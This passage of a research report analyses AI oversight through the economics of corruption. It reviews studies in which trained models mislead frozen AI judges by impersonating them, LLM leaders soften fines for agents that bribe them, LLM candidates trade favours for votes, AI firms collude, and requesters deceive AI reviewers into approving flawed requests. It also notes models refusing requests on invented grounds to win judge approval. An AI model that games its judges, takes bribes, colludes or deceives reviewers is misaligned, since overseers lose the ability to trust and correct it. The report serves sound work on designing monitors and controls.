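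Suppose the judge in the simple game reviews 10% of the answers that the auditor leaves unchecked, and deducts 10 from the auditor's reward for each missed error it finds. Ignoring a bad answer then lowers the auditor's reward by 1 on average. Catching it therefore leaves the auditor 2 better off than ignoring it, instead of 1, and good behaviour rises from 60% to 76%.

If the judge reviews more than 25% of those answers, the solver's best choice is to behave well whatever the auditor does. With $r_M = -3$, more than 12.5% is enough. Random review lets the principal move first, which makes harsh penalties useful again. A less accurate judge has to review more, about 42% at the original penalty if it condemns 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones.

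Another option is to plant faults. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. In the example, checking is worthwhile for the auditor if at least 40% of answers are bad. If the reward for a catch rises to 5, that threshold drops to about 11%. The company could then make one in nine of the answers sent to the auditor a planted fault, and checking would remain worthwhile even if the solver never misbehaved. The auditor must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, or it will check only the planted ones.

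### Judges that do not learn

Developers could freeze an auditor's weights to keep training from making it lax, but the model it judges can still learn to make it check less carefully. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only verdicts from a weaker, frozen AI judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

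The model had learned to sound authoritative and to add remarks that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model had misled the judge but had not changed its weights, so the judge would presumably have examined an honest newcomer's work as carefully as before.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which received more reward the less often the judge accepted the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. A critic rewarded this way has no reason to become lax, but it also gains from false accusations, the problem that Polinsky and Shavell call framing. Even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack nearly all of them. Without a word limit,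 the critic soon won almost every case because the judge favoured long arguments, and against a weakened judge it invented quotations.

A stricter judge is not necessarily safer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 2026 study, trained models of three sizes on the verdicts of AI judges. After one round, the judges accepted about 90% of wrong answers, up from between 44% and 65%, though the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. The judge that started out strictest ended up accepting the largest share of wrong answers, 93%. Training on the true answers instead improved accuracy and left the judge's leniency unchanged.

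A model has to stumble on a weakness before training can reinforce exploiting it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted any answer lacking the usual box around the final result. An ordinary model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to leave out the box. In another run, a model learned to do so after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers.

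Regrading by a second judge, the AI counterpart of Gujarat's repeat measurements, may not expose the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the larger judge detected the drop in quality. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger judge also gave the models high scores, but the models had earned them with a formula that misled both judges. They declined requests on invented grounds and vouched for their own refusals. One small model trained this way beat a far more capable one in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, as judged by a third AI system.

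## Language-model leaders who are offered bribes

Agarwal and colleagues' solver had no way to bribe its auditor. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested language models that could bribe the model judging them. In each of its 4,320 games, one model, the leader, could fine the four other players in its group. In two-thirds of the games, those players could send the leader points before it decided. With one of the two models tested, leaders fined free riders who had sent them points far less than other free riders.

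### The public goods game

Economists study cooperation with the public goods game. Each of $n$ players receives an endowment $e$ and puts some amount $c_i$ of it into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by $r$ and divides it equally, so player $i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \rho C,$$

where $C$ is the total that all players contribute and $\rho = r/n$ is what each player gets back for every point in the pool. When $r$ lies between 1 and $n$, contributing a point costs the giver $1-\rho$ but adds $r-1$ to the group's total earnings.

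Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, gives an example in which ten people have $10 each and can contribute to a pool that is tripled and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, each goes home with $30. Someone who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything goes home with $37. In Western countries, people usually contribute about half at first, and contributions then dwindle towards zero.

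Players contribute more if they can pay to punish each other, but many leave the punishing to others, and those who punish may face revenge. Appointing one player as leader, with a budget for punishment, reduces both problems. In this report's terms, the leader is the overseer, the other players are the overseen agents, and the principal is whoever wants the group to earn as much as possible.

### Bribery among people

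In 2017 Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested how easily bribery could undermine such a leader. They recruited 274 people in Canada, who played in groups of four to seven with a new, randomly chosen leader each round. Members could offer the leader some of their 10 points. The leader could punish each member, accept their offer or do nothing, so a leader who accepted a member's bribe could not also punish that member.

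Average contributions were 25% lower when bribery was possible. Leaders who could remove three points from a member for each point they spent were about twice as likely to accept bribes as leaders who could remove only one. In groups where the pool had low returns, giving leaders more power raised contributions when bribery was impossible but lowered them when it was possible. A leader can gain more from a small bribe from every member than from a share of the pool.

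The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. Partial disclosure revealed the leader's contribution. Full disclosure also revealed every member's contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader did in response. Full disclosure raised contributions when the leader was powerful or the pool paid well, but they remained lower than without bribery. When the leader was weak and the pool paid poorly, full disclosure had no effect and partial disclosure reduced contributions by a further tenth of a standard deviation.

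The harm was therefore small and came only from the partial version. Muthukrishna argues that seeing others' behaviour discourages bribery only among people who already disapprove of it. In a poor group with a weak leader, members mainly learn from a public record how much to pay.

### The language-model version

Language models have played public goods games with punishment before. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), they chose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other, so there was no single enforcer to bribe.

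Baltaji and Varshney put five copies of one model in each group and kept the same leader for all 15 rounds. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its series according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast model that Anthropic recommends for simple, well-defined tasks (*Claude Haiku 5.5*).

Every player receives 10 points a round. The leader sees what everyone contributed, accepts or rejects any payments, and then separately chooses a fine for each member. The leader spends no points to fine someone, and the fined points leave the game. Unlike the leaders in the human experiment, this leader can take a payment and still fine the member who made it, so any leniency is its own choice.

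The games came in three configurations:

- Fines only: members can contribute to the pool or keep their points.
- Payments allowed: members can also send points to the leader or to each other, with a short private note.
- Scripted payer: payments are allowed, and one member follows a fixed script, contributing nothing and offering the leader 1 point every round.

All prompts tell the model to maximise its own total earnings. "Self-interested" leaders receive no other goal. "Mixed" leaders also have a responsibility to maximise the group's combined earnings. "Group-first" leaders have both goals and an instruction to put the group first if the two conflict.

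In half the games, all players saw a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, and the leader's responses and fines. Baltaji and Varshney also varied the return $\rho$ (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) and the leader's budget for fines, which was three times as large in half the games as in the other half. They ran each combination 20 times.

### What one point buys

Suppose each contributed point returns 0.5 points to every player, and the leader and three members contribute 6 points each. The fourth member has three options. For free riding, the example uses the average fines that self-interested Luna leaders imposed when the record was private, which were 7.7 points without a bribe offer and 1.8 points with one.

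| Fourth member's choice | Points kept | Share of the pool | Payment | Fine | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute all 10 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Contribute nothing, offer nothing | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Contribute nothing, offer 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1.8 | 19.2 |

The offer costs 1 point and saves 5.9 in fines, for a net gain of 4.9. A member who makes no offer earns more by contributing than by free riding, but free riding with the offer earns the most. The example assumes that the leader does not fine a full contributor. The two fines are also averages over all returns, budgets and sizes of offer, so an actual 1-point offer at this return might have reduced the fine by more or less than 5.9.

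The leader also loses from this arrangement in the long run. It receives 1 point from the bribe, but a full contribution from the same member would have raised its share of the pool by 5 points. When the leader decides on the fine, however, contributions for the round are already final, so it could keep the extra point and still impose the full fine. A leader that reduces the fine may be returning a favour or trying to encourage more bribes.

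### Luna's leniency

Luna leaders went easier on paying free riders under all three instructions.

| Luna leader | Mean fine without an offer | Mean fine with an offer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Mixed | 2.1 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Group-first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Members who contributed to the pool also got lower fines if they paid the leader. Free riders who had paid and escaped a fine did the same in the next round about 75% of the time under self-interested and mixed leaders, and 83% under group-first leaders. When a leader rejected a member's offer, the member contributed an average of 2.9 more points in the next round under self-interested leaders, 1.6 under mixed leaders and 1.2 under group-first leaders.

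The next table gives a group's total earnings per round, first with a private record and then with a public one. A group would earn 50 points if nobody contributed and the leader imposed no fines. If everyone contributed everything, it would earn 125 points, averaged across the three returns.

| Model and leader | Fines only | Payments allowed | Scripted payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 92.5 / 98.4 | 84.7 / 78.5 | 72.2 / 61.2 |
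| Luna, mixed | 84.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 58.5 |
| Luna, group-first | 97.2 / 98.3 | 91.8 / 90.0 | 74.7 / 72.1 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 83.3 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 58.0 |
| Haiku, mixed | 75.1 / 74.1 | 72.4 / 73.0 | 60.2 / 56.5 |
| Haiku, group-first | 65.6 / 70.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 61.5 / 56.2 |

With a private record, allowing payments reduced Luna groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%. Bribes can explain only part of this loss. Under self-interested leaders, Luna members offered about 0.05 points a round on average. Offers had to be whole points, so members made them in at most one turn out of twenty. Even if every offer had replaced a full contribution of 10 points, average contributions would have fallen by only 0.5, but they fell by 1.2, from 7.5 to 6.3.

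Members may also have contributed less because they could now send points to each other, or because they expected leniency without paying for it. A version in which members could pay only the leader would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

### Honest fines can still cost too much

Haiku members almost never offered their leaders anything, and when they did, leaders tended to fine them more. Even so, allowing payments reduced earnings by 11.5% under self-interested leaders. Members' contributions fell from 6.2 to 5.2 points, and average fines rose by about a quarter. Under the other two instructions, the declines were small enough to be due to chance.

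Those fines must have destroyed roughly 7 points a round, and more if the leader contributed too. At the average return, four members who contribute 5.2 points each add about 31 points to the group's earnings, but these groups earned only about 24 points more than the 50 they started with.

Baltaji and Varshney therefore distinguish enforcement integrity from enforcement calibration. A leader has integrity if private gain does not change its fines. Its fines are well calibrated if they bring in enough contributions to justify their cost. Because payments within the group cancel out, the group's total earnings in a round are

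$$W = ne + (r-1)C - F,$$

where $F$ is the sum of the fines. A fine of $f$ pays for itself only if it leads to at least

$$\frac{f}{r-1} = \frac{f}{5\rho - 1}$$

extra points of contributions in later rounds. For a fine of 7.7, that is about 3 points when the return is 0.7, 5 when it is 0.5, and 15 when it is 0.3. A leader that fines equally hard in all three settings could be doing good in one and harm in another.

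Groups did not always earn more when their leaders gave no favors in return for payments. When payments were possible and the record was private, groups with group-first Luna leaders earned the most, even though those leaders gave paying free riders a 70% discount. Group-first Haiku leaders gave no such discount, but their groups earned the least, and members contributed only 1.9 of their 10 points.

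A company could check its AI manager for integrity and calibration separately. A manager with integrity would impose the same penalty for a faulty analysis whether or not the Analyst did it a favour. To test calibration, the company could vary the size of the penalty and measure how much the Analyst's later work improves.

### One member who always pays

The scripted payer reduced earnings in every kind of group, partly because it replaced a member who would have contributed something. Baltaji and Varshney estimated this automatic loss by setting one member's average contribution to zero and leaving everyone else's behaviour unchanged. With self-interested Luna leaders and a private record, earnings fell by 14.8%, only 2.3 percentage points more than the automatic loss. With group-first Luna leaders, they fell by 18.6%, 9.0 points more than the automatic loss.

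The exception was Haiku groups with group-first leaders and a private record. Their earnings fell by just 2.6%, which could be chance and is less than the automatic loss. Baltaji and Varshney attribute the small drop to the leaders' moderate fines. But members had contributed so little before the scripted payer arrived that there was little cooperation to lose. These groups ended up with 61.5 points, hardly more than the other Haiku groups, which fell to 60.7 and 60.2 from higher starting points. With group-first leaders and a public record, earnings fell by 18.4%.

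Every scripted free rider in the experiment offered bribes, so the extra losses could come from the bribes or from having a member who never contributes, even when fined. The second explanation is more likely for Haiku, whose leaders generally kept fining members who bribed them.

### Publishing the record

When members could not make payments, Luna groups earned slightly more with a public record. When they could, the public record lowered earnings by 7.3% under self-interested Luna leaders and raised them by 9.1% under group-first Haiku leaders. The other four differences could be due to chance.

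Disclosure did more harm when the payer was scripted. Earnings fell by 4.5% to 15.2% in five of the six kinds of group, all except Luna groups with group-first leaders. Under self-interested Luna leaders, members halved their contributions, from 6.3 points to 3.15, and offered the leader about nine times as much. Offers rose by an even larger factor under the other two instructions, though from a lower base.

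This fits the idea that a public record shows members how large a bribe a leader will accept. Ortner and Chassang's scheme, by contrast, aims to make corruption harder by hiding what each monitor will accept. However, the record showed contributions and fines as well as bribes, so members may also have contributed less because they saw that someone else contributed nothing. Contributions also fell in Haiku groups with self-interested and group-first leaders, where members rarely paid anyone.

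*Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment* (Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi, 2025) separated these effects in an experiment with people. Players could bribe a computerised official for permission to contribute less than the required minimum, and nobody could see others' contributions. When the group learned whether a randomly selected member had tried to bribe the official and whether the bribe had worked, the share of players willing to bribe fell from 61% to 46%. Contributions did not rise, though. They were about 40% of players' endowments with disclosure and 43% without, close to the required minimum of a third.

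The results for language models also average over all three returns and both budgets, so they do not show whether Luna and Haiku follow the pattern in the human bribery game, where disclosure failed only when the pool's return was low and the leader was weak.

None of these games let the people or models who saw the record remove the official or leader. A company that oversees an AI manager can retrain or replace it, and could do so when the record shows that its penalties vary with the favours it receives. The company could keep the full record of favours and penalties to itself, so that workers don't see how favours affect penalties. Baltaji and Varshney suggest testing selective disclosure along with ways to review and correct a leader's decisions.

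Another option is to limit what the leader may do. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, had groups of three citizens and one official play for 20 rounds. In some groups, the official could deduct no more points than a citizen had withheld from the shared pool, so full contributors could not be punished. In others, the official could punish anyone. Bribery reduced cooperation only in the groups where the official could punish anyone, even though free riders still paid bribes in the groups with limits.

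The equivalent for an AI manager would be a rule that it can deduct points only for specific, documented faults. This would protect honest workers from having to bribe the manager for fair treatment, but it would not stop the manager from overlooking a real fault in return for a favour, which was the main problem with Luna's leaders.

### Did the agents learn to capture their leaders?

Luna fined free riders less when they offered payment, but the offers may not have caused the lower fines, because members chose when to make them. Suppose two leaders ignore offers, and one fines every free rider 1 point while the other fines them 8. Members tend to repeat an offer after escaping a fine, so suppose also that 90 of 100 free-riding turns under the lenient leader include an offer, compared with 10 of 100 under the strict one. The average fine would then be 1.7 points with an offer and 7.3 without,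 close to the observed 1.8 and 7.7, even though no offer changed any fine.

The scripted payer provides better evidence because it makes its offer regardless of what the leader is like. In those games, self-interested Luna leaders fined free riders who offered one point much less than those who offered nothing. The average fine was 1.2 instead of 6.5 in one disclosure condition and 0.3 instead of 4.1 in the other. If the member had split the savings equally with the leader, as in the bribe-splitting model, it would have given up more than twice as much in the first condition. But the free riders who offered nothing had chosen not to make an offer. A cleaner test would script two free riders in every game and pick one at random to make the offer.

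Even if the offers caused the leniency, the leaders were partly following instructions, since the prompt for group-first leaders also ends with the goal of maximising their own earnings. The results therefore show that a payment can influence a language model whose prompt tells it to maximise its earnings, and that adding an instruction to put the group first does not reliably prevent this. They are much weaker evidence about an overseer without that goal. These leaders also kept their position whatever they did and earned no salary for leading, unlike the managers in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*.

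Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment cannot separate a leader's willingness to take bribes from the members' willingness to offer them. Luna members may be good at predicting what another copy of Luna will accept. Haiku leaders received few offers apart from the scripted ones, and might behave differently with Luna members. Testing groups that mix the two models would settle this. Both are among their developers' cheaper models, so stronger models may act differently.

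Other enforcers built on language models have not shown the same leniency. In *SocialGym* (2026), models played a game in which a sheriff decides whether to inspect merchants' bags for contraband. Sheriffs inspected 53% of bags that came with a bribe and 55% of the others, so they were barely more lenient towards merchants who paid. But they also failed to treat bribes as a sign of contraband, which was in 85% of the bags that came with a bribe and 29% of the rest.

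Finally, nobody trained the models on these games. Members and leaders adapted only by reading the history in their prompts, which ended after 15 rounds. Luna members repeated offers that had worked, which is a simple kind of learning, but any influence they gained over a leader ended with the game. If capture means a lasting shift, it would require a change to the leader's weights or instructions, or a much longer game.

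Training could make the leaders more or less corruptible. If developers rewarded a leader for each decision separately, it would learn to accept every bribe, since accepting earns 1 point and rejecting earns 0. A leader trained on its earnings over the whole game might learn to refuse. When self-interested Luna leaders rejected an offer, the member contributed 2.9 more points in the next round. If the rejection caused that increase, it was worth $0.5 \times 2.9 = 1.45$ points to the leader at a return of 0.5, more than a 1-point bribe. At a return of 0.3, it was worth only 0.87 points, so the leader would earn more by accepting the bribe unless the member kept contributing more for a second round.

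## Language-model institutions with different pay and rules

Leaders in the bribery game earned nothing for leading and kept the post whatever they did. The same models might have led differently under other rules. Several experiments from 2026 changed the institution around a set of language models, for example by paying the overseer or replacing it with a program. These experiments help show whether corruption comes from the model or the rules.

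### A manager who has to win votes

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tested six models in a public goods game played in groups of five with an elected manager. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens, and each token put in the shared pool returns 0.32 to every player. The manager can reward or punish the others, and pays for both out of its own earnings. Every five rounds, the incumbent defends its record, and the candidates give speeches and may privately offer deals to individual voters. The candidate with the most votes becomes manager.

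Some models contributed much more often when they had a manager. Grok contributed something in 16% of its turns without a manager and in all of them with one. Qwen went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of turns, but it kept breaking its promises about how much it would give.

In a further experiment, the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round. Each group was made up of copies of one model. The table shows private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one player's turn in one round.

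| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models offered deals once the job paid, three for the first time. (That second number is given as four in a caption in the paper, but the paper's figures show three.) When the job instead cost the manager 3 tokens a round, the models made fewer offers.

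A salary gives candidates a reason to buy votes. A manager earns 25 tokens over five rounds. Suppose a candidate promises a voter one reward token in each of those rounds. Keeping the promise costs the manager 5 tokens and gives the voter 15, because the recipient gets three tokens for each one the manager spends on a reward. If that vote decides the election, both the candidate and the voter gain.

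But the numbers are small. With five groups per condition, Grok's rate of 1.4 means seven messages, which could all have come from one group. The paper defines a deal as a vote exchanged for a promised reward, but its sample deals from Qwen and Gemini only offer to contribute more if the other player does the same. Software sorted the messages, and nobody checked its categories against human judgement. Some of the increase may therefore be ordinary coordination.

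### Governance or corruption?

In one of Claude's messages, a candidate promises to reward players who cooperate, then asks for the recipient's vote. A human politician could say the same in public without embarrassment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* acknowledges that an outsider can hardly tell whether such a deal is governance or corruption, and reports that groups with Claude as manager earned the most.

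Group earnings alone cannot establish whether agents have captured the manager. Qwen made the most offers under a salary, and its groups earned the least. Each reward adds two tokens to the group's total regardless of why the manager gives it, so a manager that rewards only its supporters still makes the group richer.

Comparing players who contributed the same amount but voted differently would be more informative. If the manager rewards them equally, its promises were a policy for encouraging contributions. If it gives its supporters more, it was paying for votes with a budget meant to encourage work.

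Few of the deals got that far. Of those the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept 18%, the voter broke 39%, and the manager broke 33%. The number of offers is therefore a poor measure of how much any manager's decisions changed.

### Why a salary did not buy honesty

Becker and Stigler proposed deterring bribes by paying officials enough that they would not risk losing their jobs, but this works only if someone might expose the bribes. In this game no rule forbade deals and nobody looked for them, so a salary of 5 tokens, or even 500, could not have deterred them.

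In practice, groups also rarely replaced their first manager. Single-model groups never did so in the 27 elections that the paper counts. Mixed-model groups did so in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Grok and Claude.

A higher salary also makes votes worth more, because it goes to whoever wins the election. Olken notes in *Corruption Lecture* that Becker and Stigler also suggested selling the enforcer's job, so that the buyer would pay for its extra value in advance. Candidates in this game offered to buy the job too, but from the players they would oversee. The Gujarat audits had a similar flaw, since plants chose their own auditors.

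The result therefore does not contradict the theory, which nobody has yet tested on these models. A proper test would vary both the salary and the share of private messages inspected at random, and would remove any manager found to have bought votes. According to the theory, higher pay should reduce deals when inspections are frequent, but increase them or have no effect when there are no inspections.

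Evidence from people is also mixed. According to the World Bank's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2018), Ghana doubled police pay in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on its roads. Officers then put more effort into collecting bribes, and lorry drivers paid them more in total.

Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026), in *Revisiting the Link between Politicians’ Salaries and Corruption*, found the opposite among local politicians in eleven EU countries. Mayors' pay in these countries jumps when a town's population passes certain thresholds. The researchers scored public contracts for warning signs of corruption, such as a single bidder or a missing call for tenders. At the 25 thresholds where only pay changed, the average score fell from about 0.12 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 97 thresholds, many of which also change other policies, it fell by only about 5%. Both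 studies tracked changes in pay but not in the risk of dismissal, so they cannot show whether that risk explains the difference.

### Three simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) changed the whole structure of authority. In their simulations, each agent plays an institution such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. Another language model, the game master, passes on messages, decides the result of each action and keeps a record.

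The paper defines three stylised governments. The "communist" one has 21 institutions under a concentrated executive and uses central planning. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and bodies that represent workers and cooperatives. The "federal" one has 28, with separate branches modelled on the United States. The labels refer only to these sets of rules and are not a guide to real countries.

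A separate AI judge read the transcripts in 28,112 segments and looked for 14 kinds of abuse, from bribery to blocking an audit. A run counts as a failure if at least one segment passes thresholds for severity and confidence. "Core corruption" covers eight of the 14 kinds and counts as "severe" if its severity is at least 4 out of 5.

| Model | Outcome | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
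| gpt-5-mini | Any failure | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| | Core corruption | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| | Severe | 50% | 10% | 16.7% |
| claude-4-5-sonnet | Any failure | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| | Core corruption | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| | Severe | 10% | 0% | 40% |

Four small Qwen models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, failed in 115 of 120 runs. The 4-billion-parameter model had at least one severe case in every run under every government.

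Each percentage comes from 8 to 12 runs. Under the socialist rules, gpt-5-mini had 3 failures in 10 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Claude had 1 failure in 10 runs under the socialist rules and 8 in 10 under the federal rules, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Its 4 failures in 10 runs under the communist rules could differ from either result by chance.

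To check the judge, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru had at least three people rate each of 200 segments. A majority of raters agreed with the judge on 82% of the segments it flagged as corrupt, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments that a majority considered corrupt. Because the judge missed corrupt segments more often than it wrongly flagged others, the researchers call their corruption rates mildly conservative.

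That holds for segments but not necessarily for runs, because a single false alarm is enough to fail a run. Runs average roughly 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, and its errors were independent, 78% of clean runs would count as failures. The thresholds should filter out some false alarms, but the human check did not measure how many. Wordier models and governments with more institutions may also produce longer transcripts, which give the judge more chances to flag something.

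Regulatory capture is one of the study's 14 kinds of abuse, but the study does not include it in core corruption or report a separate rate for it.

### Does structure matter more than the model?

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, at least for models that do not fail every time. The published rates for gpt-5-mini and Claude support this conclusion. Averaged over the two models, the share of runs with any failure ranges from 20% under the socialist rules to 78% under the federal rules. Averaged over the three governments, the share is 43% for Claude and 64% for gpt-5-mini.

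With all six models included, the comparison reverses, and averages vary more across models (43% to 100%) than across governments (68% to 89%). The models that always fail do not explain this. On severe corruption, averages still range from 17% to 77% across models and from 34% to 55% across governments after excluding the one Qwen model that failed every run.

Neither comparison is quite fair, since five or six models tend to span a wider range than three governments simply because there are more of them, and choosing different models or governments would change the ranges. The researchers' suggestion that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any structure is hard to believe of a model with 4 billion parameters when Claude, which is far more capable, failed least often.

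The worst structure also depended on the model. Claude failed most often under the federal rules, while gpt-5-mini failed slightly more often under the communist ones. The governments differ in their institutions, economies and number of agents, so the results don't show which rule made the socialist version safer. An experiment could test this by starting from the federal version and changing one thing at a time, such as who may block a payment.

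*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, though of trading rather than corruption. Four models each played the same four buyers and four sellers under five sets of market rules. Traders realised 89% of the possible gains when a central process matched sealed bids, and 56% when they bargained in random pairs. The models' averages across the five sets of rules ranged from 57% to 81%, so changing the rules mattered slightly more than changing the model.

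The best rules again depended on the model. Claude realised 81% of the gains when traders arrived one at a time and could accept a standing offer or post their own, but 33% in paired bargaining. Gemini realised 35% under the first set of rules and 81% in paired bargaining. A company that tests its AI manager under one set of rules may learn little about how the same model would behave under another.

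### Sanctions without discretion

A company could remove an overseer's discretion instead of looking for a model or structure that makes the overseer honest. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a simulated market where two AI firms each make two products. Firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers graded this market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product compared with ordinary competition.

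They ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored.

In the third, a program rather than a language model detected violations and chose penalties, using fixed, public rules. It checked the firms' output for signs of violations, such as heavy specialisation. Penalties rose from a warning to a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. A firm could regain good standing by staying within the limits for several rounds.

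| | No governance | Written ban | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban alone did almost nothing to lower the average grade, which rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The sanctions lowered it for all six models and pairs of models. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 427 fines, so the sanctions did not work by threat alone.

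Firms in the third condition also received a notice every round that listed what the program monitored and advised them to diversify. Some of the improvement may have come from these notices rather than from the fines. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much collusion the sanctions stopped, because the grade and the program's rules rely on the same measurements. In the researchers' setup, the price of each product is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the two firms' total output of it, and each firm has a unit cost of 40 for one product and 50 for the other. The researchers took these numbers from an earlier study they set out to replicate.

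| | Ordinary competition | Both firms cut output by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the firm's cheaper product | 46.7 | 35 |
| Output of its other product | 26.7 | 20 |
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,588 |

Customers pay about 15% more and both firms gain, but neither firm specialises more than before and market shares stay the same. This market would get a grade of 0. But the program also checks for sudden moves in the same direction, so the firms would have to make their cuts gradually or at different times. Total profits in the experiment fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 under the sanctions, which suggests that the firms did little of this undetected. But fines also reduce profits, and the paper does not show how much of the fall came from fines.

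An overseer program without discretion is hard to capture. It has no reward that a firm could raise and no prompt that a firm could appeal to, and it would apply its rules as strictly to the hundredth violation as to the first. Anyone can replay its decisions from the public rules and the log. Firms can also work out the penalty for a violation in advance, which makes deterrence more reliable.

But the principal has to accept the rules' weaknesses. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, as the firms in He's simulations did when regulators published machine-readable limits. The program also cannot exempt a firm that specialises for an innocent reason. Someone still has to choose and revise the thresholds. If the firms supply the data for those revisions, they may be able to capture the person or model that writes the rules instead of the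 program that applies them.

Many tasks have no suitable measurement. For the company with the sales data, a program can confirm that the Database agent's queries ran and that the figures in a report match the database, but it cannot determine whether the Analyst's summary is misleading. The company needs a manager to judge that, and workers can try to influence the manager's judgement by talking to it.

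### Talking an overseer round

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attempts succeed. An AI reviewer had to approve or reject requests under a written policy, and every request contained a flaw that gave the reviewer grounds to reject it. The researchers told a second model to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. The instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by an average of 31.2 percentage points across three kinds of review, compared with 18.9 for the instruction to persuade and 5.7 for the instruction to coerce.

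Reviewers handled open pressure well. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it did not affect the decision. False claims influenced them much more, so a company that has only seen its manager resist threats should not assume that the manager will also resist deception.

The model making the request mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in 95% of the conversations where it was told to coerce the reviewer. Instructions did not reliably predict what other models did, since 57% of the conversations meant to test honest persuasion contained a false claim.

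Part of the effect comes from allowing repeated attempts. In the comparison runs, the reviewer's first decision was final, whereas a model told to exert influence could continue after a rejection, sending up to four messages in all. If a reviewer wrongly approved 10% of bad requests and each decision were independent, at least one of four attempts would succeed 34% of the time without any skill at persuasion. A company could limit this by making the first decision final or by sending appeals to a different reviewer.

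These conversations do not amount to capture, because nothing carried over from one to the next and the models were following instructions to influence the reviewer. They do show that a reviewer with discretion is weakest on claims it cannot check. In the code reviews, many approvals relied on such claims about how the software would run, which the reviewer repeated as fact. A manager could look up these facts in records the workers cannot edit, ignore claims it cannot confirm, and still use its judgement on everything else.

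## How much power over rewards to give a monitor that may be biased

Smith and colleagues' reviewers could only approve or reject a request. An overseer can also set an agent's rewards or limit its actions. The more power an overseer has, the more harm it can do if captured. The economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris compare these kinds of power in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, in a model where a weak monitor oversees a stronger agent.

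Suppose the company with the sales data wants its Analyst to forecast growth on a scale from 0 to 1. The right forecast is $\theta$, and every value on the scale is equally likely. The Analyst learns $\theta$ but prefers to forecast $\theta + b$, perhaps because optimistic reports have earned it more reward in the past. The manager cannot work out $\theta$. It does know the Analyst's bias $b$, and it has a bias $w$ of its own, so it would like the forecast to be $\theta + w$. If the Analyst forecasts $a$, their losses are

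$$\text{company: } (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{Analyst: } (a-\theta-b)^2, \qquad \text{manager: } (a-\theta-w)^2.$$

Because the losses are squares, an error twice as large costs four times as much.

The company can give the manager one of three powers:

- Approval: the manager lets the Analyst forecast freely, or blocks it, in which case the company uses a fixed forecast of ½.
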